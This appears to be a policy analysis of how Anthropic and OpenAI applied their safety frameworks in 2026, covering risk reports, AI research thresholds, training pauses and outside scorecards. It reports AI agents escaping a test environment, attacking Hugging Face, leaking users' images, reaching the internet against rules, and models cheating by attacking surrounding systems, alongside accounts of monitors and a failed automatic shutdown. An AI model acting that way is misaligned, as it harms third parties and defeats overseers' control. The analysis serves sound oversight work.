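The report disclosed a serious failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This eleven-month gap began in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its assessment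 for known types of weapon for the worse.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as low too, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose, provided it was not leaving out the worst. The classifier gap is good evidence that a duty to report can expose failures. It also shows that a safeguard can score well in tests while a large share of traffic bypasses it.

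The reports have been candid, but their reasoning has been less impressive. METR, which had access to some non-public material, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR (2026) expected the public version to include them. The review thus improved the report, but nothing suggests that it affected a model release.

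The terms of these reviews varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, one of the August reviews, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to redact the text or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report.

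Under the policy's stricter terms, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, must see nearly everything, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission a review on these terms only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important evidence, or if the Trust asks for one. When METR reviewed the 2026 reports, Anthropic had not yet designated any model as past that threshold.

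### Goals met, moved and dropped

The first Roadmap goals Anthropic completed were modest. By 2 April 2026 it had launched two "moonshot" projects on unconventional ways to secure its models and finished an internal report on how long to keep users' data for safety purposes. Both goals were activities, so Anthropic could complete them regardless of what the projects or the report achieved.

| Goal | Target date | What happened |
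|---|---|---|
| Launch moonshot security projects | Not stated in the April update | Achieved by 2 April 2026 |
| Write a report on data retention | Not stated in the April update | Finished on 29 March 2026; no new goal followed |
| Complete the first phase of a moonshot project | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, ten days before it was due |
| Outperform outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Reported complete on 6 October 2026 |
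| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October 2026 |

Anthropic said it delayed the moonshot so that the same people could work on a broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated computer networks, the idea under study, were feasible within one or two years. These are reasonable grounds for moving a date, but a company that had simply fallen behind would give the same ones, and outsiders have little evidence for telling which is the case.

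The data retention case is odder. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not, and it announced on time that it would not. It explained that it was starting a major project on data retention, but that other internal processes would move the work along well enough. The argument for the Roadmap is that public dates make a company do things it would otherwise put off, yet Anthropic decided that a public date would add nothing in this case.

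Most of the remaining goals are projects, and the company itself judges whether they are complete. The security programme, for example, is due by 1 July 2027 and requires a "strong majority" of the listed improvements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the goal added in October, a document on how policy might address the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. Anthropic will meet this goal by publishing the document, regardless of what governments do with it.

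### The red-teaming goal

One goal, set in February 2026, had a measurable outcome. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme rewards outsiders for their findings. The internal method would attack the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success because it did not know whether the research would work.

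Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system did better than the human participants in 23 of 24 tests and found the weaknesses within 48 hours.

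This is the clearest success of the new approach. Anthropic stated the comparison in advance, chose human opponents who were paid to win, and beat them by a margin too large to be luck. The work is also useful because a company that can run such a test in two days can check each change to its classifiers without waiting months for outsiders to try them.

One reservation is that Anthropic both designed the comparison and judged the result. Another is that the original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison were for biological weapons. Bounty hunters may also be a weak stand-in for the opponents Anthropic had in mind when it set the goal, who included state-sponsored teams.

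More importantly, the goal measured the skill of the attackers rather than the strength of the defence. Finding more holes is evidence of stronger classifiers only once Anthropic has fixed the holes and the same system can no longer find new ones. A later goal could use the system to set a key control indicator, such as a minimum number of hours before it finds a working jailbreak.

### A threshold for the speed of AI research

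Anthropic has had much more trouble measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. It is concerned that models that improve their successors could start a feedback loop, which would make all other dangers arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

Version 3.0 put the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This kept the old idea of doubled progress measured against a fixed historical period. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April, calling the changes mostly clarifications, and rewrote it in July. Under version 3.4, the company crosses it in either of two ways:

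- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

The earlier rate has also become more demanding. Progress must now be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

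Because gains multiply, doubling the rate has a bigger effect than one might expect. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year brings

$$9^2 = 81 \text{ times}$$

instead of 18.

The July revision settled a question that had come up inside Anthropic about whether AI's contribution counts if it only offsets slower growth in computing power, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that it would not count, even though the contribution would be enormous, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This reading is sensible if the danger is a runaway loop, but it also means that a developer could depend almost entirely on AI for its research and still be below this part of the threshold.

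Each of these conditions requires a judgement about what would have happened if Anthropic's researchers had no AI help. If an earlier speed-up came from ordinary causes such as more staff, it does not count towards the threshold, and it may also raise the baseline that later progress has to double. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come from factors other than AI, and put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

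METR examined the same evidence with access to the private version of the report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR considered the public account of the acceleration understated. The private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year rather than 81. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

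The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's wider study put the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. That range is wide enough for honest analysts to put the same company on either side of the threshold, so the decision depends on who makes it and how cautious they are.

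Readers cannot easily make the judgement themselves, because they have to rely on METR's description of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem the threshold is meant to detect.

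### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner traced how one warning about AI research changed over three filings:

- On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had in fact failed to notice one in time in the past. This version also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
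- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic published the system card, or safety documentation, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company said in the card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing the whole research staff. The card is compatible with the filing, because the filing was a forecast about the company, not an assessment of this model.

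A company that waited for proof of doubled progress would get it late, because a benchmark score reflects work that researchers did months before. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay, but a forecast is harder to check than a test result. In the filing, Anthropic did not state which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Some of its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish.

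This episode somewhat supports the argument that dropping the pause would make Anthropic more candid. The company declared a threshold met even though its latest model had not clearly met it and its outside reviewer had called an earlier crossing only plausible. But candour was also easier because the declaration no longer obliged Anthropic to stop anything. Where the declaration appeared suggests another motive, since companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have done as much as the policy to make the decision public.

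### What the policy then required

Anthropic's plans for this threshold are mostly activities. It would complete its moonshot security projects and run systematic checks of its models' behaviour, including studies of their internal workings. The plans also include raising its internal red-teaming above the level of its bug bounty, which it had just done. Under what it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

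In its Roadmap, Anthropic had thought AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But it declared the threshold met seven weeks before 1 January 2027, the target date for "eyes on everything", its main monitoring system. Under version 3.4, it could continue training in the meantime.

The remaining commitments to delay apply when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model. A determination based on future models might meet that condition, depending on how soon Anthropic expects them. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all close competitors could show their models were safe. Neither is easy to establish while OpenAI and Google are also building frontier models. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must commission a full outside review, because that duty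 depends on a report covering a model past the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model had passed it.

The 2025 policy would have required much more. Once a model crossed the policy's highest AI research threshold, Anthropic would have had to stop training equally capable models until it had ASL-4 security, unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. That threshold also depended on what a model could do, so the company might still have argued in November that no model had reached it.

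### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was slowing down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research would continue, and no incident had prompted the delay.

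Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause in general releases was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

Amodei still regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He argues that the field has reached its most dangerous stretch and should go through it more slowly. He proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise later.

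The training delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues and other developers do not have to wait. The pause in releases affects who can use Anthropic's models more than how fast the company can build the next ones.

### Whether the policy caused it

The policy did not prescribe the delay, though the delay came three weeks after the declaration and could be read as a response to it. None of Anthropic's plans for the threshold includes a delay to training or a halt to general releases, and Amodei called the measures voluntary and unilateral. Version 3.1 had added that Anthropic might pause in situations the policy did not cover, which left the decision to its leaders.

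The burden on Anthropic was heavier than that of the ASL-3 safeguards, because it was postponing its next model and withholding new ones from general customers while trying to sell shares. It may have gained credibility in return, since a company that asks Congress to limit the speed of AI development is more convincing if it has already slowed down. But a company that wanted only publicity could have gotten it with less sacrifice.

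Comparison with other developers suggests that the policy did not cause Anthropic's training delay. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September 2026, within a few months of Anthropic's delay but under a different framework. More capable models, worried staff and outside pressure are likelier causes, because both companies had them. Anthropic's history also supports this explanation. It never used the binding commitment to pause that it had from 2023 to early 2026, and it delayed a training run nine months after giving that commitment up.

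From the published record, the delay therefore appears to have been the leadership's choice. The policy may have contributed indirectly, because under it staff had to measure the speed of research, METR had something definite to review, and the company had to decide whether a threshold had been crossed. All of this could have influenced Amodei's thinking. Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly point out that Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, and critics can reply that its leadership is equally free to end the slowdown.

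The training delay will be easy to verify in January if Anthropic discloses the start date. The pause in general releases is harder to judge. Anthropic can now measure whether its filters have improved, using the red-teaming system it finished in October. If it published a score that the filters must reach, the pause would become an if-then commitment rather than a discretionary one. Without a published score, the people who want to release the next model will also decide when the filters are good enough.

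## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the pauses of 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI was committed to halting development if one of its models became dangerous enough, until it had specified how to protect that model. Anthropic was about to give up a similar commitment. In August, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level of danger, less than three weeks after discovering that models it was testing had attacked another company's systems. OpenAI changed its practices a great deal that summer, and working out how much of the change the threshold caused takes some care.

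### High and Critical

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the beta, welcomed its separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the two lower grades because they had no practical role in the company's work. It defines High and Critical thresholds in three fields.

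| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a weapon without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
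| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sets a far lower bar of 50 deaths or \$1 billion.

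OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a High model and, in the first two fields, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be. It promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

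These are capability thresholds, but only the one for self-improvement includes a number. Staff run automated tests with warning scores set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. A high score alone does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper tests. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and the protection against each. Staff must choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and the level it must reach, so this process obligation requires the company to set its own outcome measures. The beta version of the framework relied on repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach OpenAI now calls flawed.

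The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or act without it. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Unless the board steps in, the executives who answer for the company's commercial results therefore also decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop.

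A clause in the framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition makes the clause narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it slowed work on Astra or when it designated the model as Critical.

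By then OpenAI had already dealt with models at the High level. ChatGPT Agent reached it for biology in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began to plan as though every new model might reach High for cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that category.

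### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. The company has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

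The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was not monitoring them, because it had underestimated what they could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as staff use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

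Fortune (2026) reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the system customers were using was better protected than the one in OpenAI's laboratory.

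The framework had partly allowed for this by requiring safeguards against a misaligned High model, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". It is unclear whether a test counts as deployment, even one involving thousands of agents. In the same month, AI safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. The agents had carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, which supports their view. But the Critical threshold also requires a new strategy and a well-defended target, and the framework does not define either.

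The attack exposes a weakness in any duty that starts at a capability threshold. The duty has no effect until the developer recognises the capability, so a model that the developer underestimates gets too few safeguards. A process obligation to monitor every test, whatever the model's rating, avoids this problem but takes more work, because the developer also has to monitor models that turn out to be harmless.

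Tests before release had also missed problems in another model. On the day it discovered the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. A limited group of staff had used the model and run into new kinds of failure, so the company paused their access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

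### Astra, from suspicion to release

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In late July, it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for its latest models intended for release.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. It planned to let government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

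Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. However, the framework calls for a "halt", and some training and testing of Astra continued. The wording left OpenAI room to do this. OpenAI must halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it can end the halt by writing a standard. It defined stricter security requirements in August. "Cannot rule out" was also weaker than a finding that Astra had crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model counted as past a threshold unless the company could show that it was not. OpenAI's duty to halt has no such rule, although the framework requires extra safeguards for a model forecast to become Critical.

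By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but many Astra runs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that were new to OpenAI's testers. In expert-led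 trials, it turned previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system into working attacks.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and the published results cover less than that. OpenAI had to use judgement, and it chose the more cautious reading. The timing made caution easier, though, because OpenAI announced the designation after it had restarted the large run, and together with its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. If it had made the same finding on 7 August, continuing any development would have been much harder to explain. Anthropic likewise applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 once they were ready.

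OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with several conditions:

- Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. OpenAI planned to extend this to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Accounts that the company considered risky would meet more refusals than others.
- Monitors would read the model's reasoning and actions and stop any that looked unauthorised, even at the cost of interrupting some legitimate work.

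In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover only the models' own refusals, before other layers of protection came into play. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

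These measurements of safeguards are useful, but OpenAI did not announce what scores it had required. The framework calls for a required score for each safeguard, and without it, readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. The cheating test also resembles a failure that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying to train out of its models, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

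### The second pause

On 20 September, seventeen days after Astra's release, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline sent messages to a public chatbot during an information-search test. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls in August, and Kahn concludes that those controls were insufficient.

Under the August rules, OpenAI's systems were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the run. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the alert came promptly but the run went on for more than two hours because an automatic shutdown failed.

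OpenAI therefore had a clear rule and a working alarm, but the stop still failed. A timed shutdown drill might have revealed the fault. The 2025 framework had given safety drills a lower priority, on the grounds that continuous attacks by testers were a more durable way to check safeguards.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet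 access.

OpenAI said it would end this pause once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked the system further to look for other gaps. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued for something similar after the first pause. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, she calls that pause a positive sign but says that slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to reach a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. In September, OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its condition for resuming.

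### Threshold or incident

OpenAI's announcements say enough about dates and reasons to sort most of the changes by what set them off.

| What OpenAI did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face attack |
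| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security | Critical threshold |
| Monitored Astra whenever it used tools | Critical threshold |
| Held back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Restricted advanced cybersecurity work at Astra's release | Critical threshold |
| Stopped training and testing its most capable models in September | Second escape |

Incidents caused both general pauses in training. The first began before OpenAI made its finding about Astra, and the second followed an escape rather than a new test result. The threshold affected only how OpenAI developed and released one model.

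Even that effect is hard to isolate, because OpenAI's models had just attacked another business, which gave the company good reason to read the next set of hacking scores cautiously. A more relaxed company could have put off the "cannot rule out" judgement. But OpenAI had been preparing for models that were better at hacking since at least December 2025, and the Critical threshold gave staff a definition to test Astra against. Without the threshold, the company would probably still have tightened its security, but it would have had less reason to announce its suspicion the morning after forming it.

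OpenAI's quick response is a point in the framework's favour. The company acted within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the capability, and weeks before it was sure. It followed the framework's exact terms less well, since it slowed development instead of halting it and did not update the framework before it had a Critical model.

OpenAI almost certainly took on burdens it would have preferred to avoid. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) of the runs it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between runs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost instead of charging customers for it, while preparing to sell shares to the public. However, most of these burdens came from the incident. The burden that came from the threshold was the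 delay to Astra, and outsiders cannot tell how long it was because OpenAI did not publish the original release date.

Comparison with other companies is not very informative. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but this happened after Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access, and no other company had an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Staff concerns are another possible influence. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers had left.

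Comparing OpenAI's own models is more informative. From 7 August, the company monitored Astra whenever it used tools, but required monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol only in training and tests. OpenAI had just been through the same incident in both cases, so the difference probably came from the threshold. But Astra was also more capable, and a careful developer might have monitored it more closely anyway. OpenAI applied its strictest security to all cyber-related work as well as to Astra, which suggests it did not rely on the rating alone.

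### Safety cases for training runs

The framework's thresholds apply to models, but on 28 September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed a requirement for each training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those British offshore operators submit. OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim, because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make a safety case harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

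卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs. The team that wants to train a model writes a safety case explaining how it will align, contain and monitor the model. A colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every run that relies on that case. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and OpenAI is to publish its findings after any serious incident.

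Most of these are process obligations, and they fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The documentation is required for any frontier run, even if no one has recognised that the model is dangerous. The veto is stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has, because one sceptical executive can stop a run without persuading the others. But unlike the British officials who assess offshore safety cases, OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines give auditors and the board's safety committee access to the documents but no veto.

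By 18 November, OpenAI was describing some of this as current practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

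The 35-second limit is a key control indicator for the part of the system that failed in September, and an outsider with access could check it with a stopwatch. But it covers only the last step, after someone gives the order. Before that, a monitor has to detect the problem and a person may have to confirm it, which could take up to an hour under the August rules. A fuller measure would count the time from when the model first misbehaves.

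The Preparedness Framework itself has changed more slowly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the plan as a complete rewrite. OpenAI designated and released Astra under the 2025 text. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and the November document describes the company's current practices but does not update its commitments. OpenAI could quietly drop a safeguard that is only a practice, whereas any change to the framework goes through a set procedure, starting with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

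### Thresholds for every developer

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, and Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its commitment to pause. In late 2026, OpenAI responded to this problem by proposing thresholds that all the leading developers would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested common limits in November. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. They want to limit how far AI systems can exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as people become more capable and more confident that the systems are safe. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model.

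To tell when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. OpenAI has published how its scores changed over time to help establish a common measure. Other developers could report theirs without revealing how they trained their models, but everyone would have to use the same sample of text and count its pieces the same way.

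Kaplan's objection to limits based on loss also applies here. Such limits don't account for reinforcement learning, the training that OpenAI paused in the summer, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a model that learned to hack at that stage. Detecting such a model would depend largely on the other tests, which developers would also have to agree on.

OpenAI's proposal is an if-then commitment that specifies neither where the first threshold would be nor what a developer would have to do to pass the check on monitoring. The events of September suggest figures the check could use, such as the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors catch and the time from the first forbidden action to a complete stop. Agreement on such figures would also weaken the case for the framework's clause about rivals, since a developer could no longer cite a competitor's lower standards as a reason to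 relax its own.

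## What outside reviewers found when they checked company promises

Shared thresholds would work only if someone outside the companies could check who had met them. Outsiders have already tried to check developers' promises, and three studies report the results as scores. Google got 77% in one, 20% in another and a C in the third. The scores differ so much mainly because the graders looked at different things.

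### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of weaknesses
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do
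- study risks to society
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had still not done so at the time of their assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. 01.AI and MiniMax were not among the original sixteen. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

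In February 2025, xAI had only a draft safety framework, which included specific capability thresholds. In July, it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

### Three ways to grade a developer

| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they graded | The text of safety frameworks | What companies disclosed about keeping the White House commitments | Documents, disclosures, test results and incidents |
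| Sample | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 16 companies, 30 indicators | 9 companies, 37 indicators |
| Scoring | 0% to 100% on each criterion | Yes or no on each indicator | Letter grades from seven experts |
| Lowest and highest | Cohere 8%, Anthropic 34% | Apple 13%, OpenAI 83% | Mistral F, Anthropic C+ |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |

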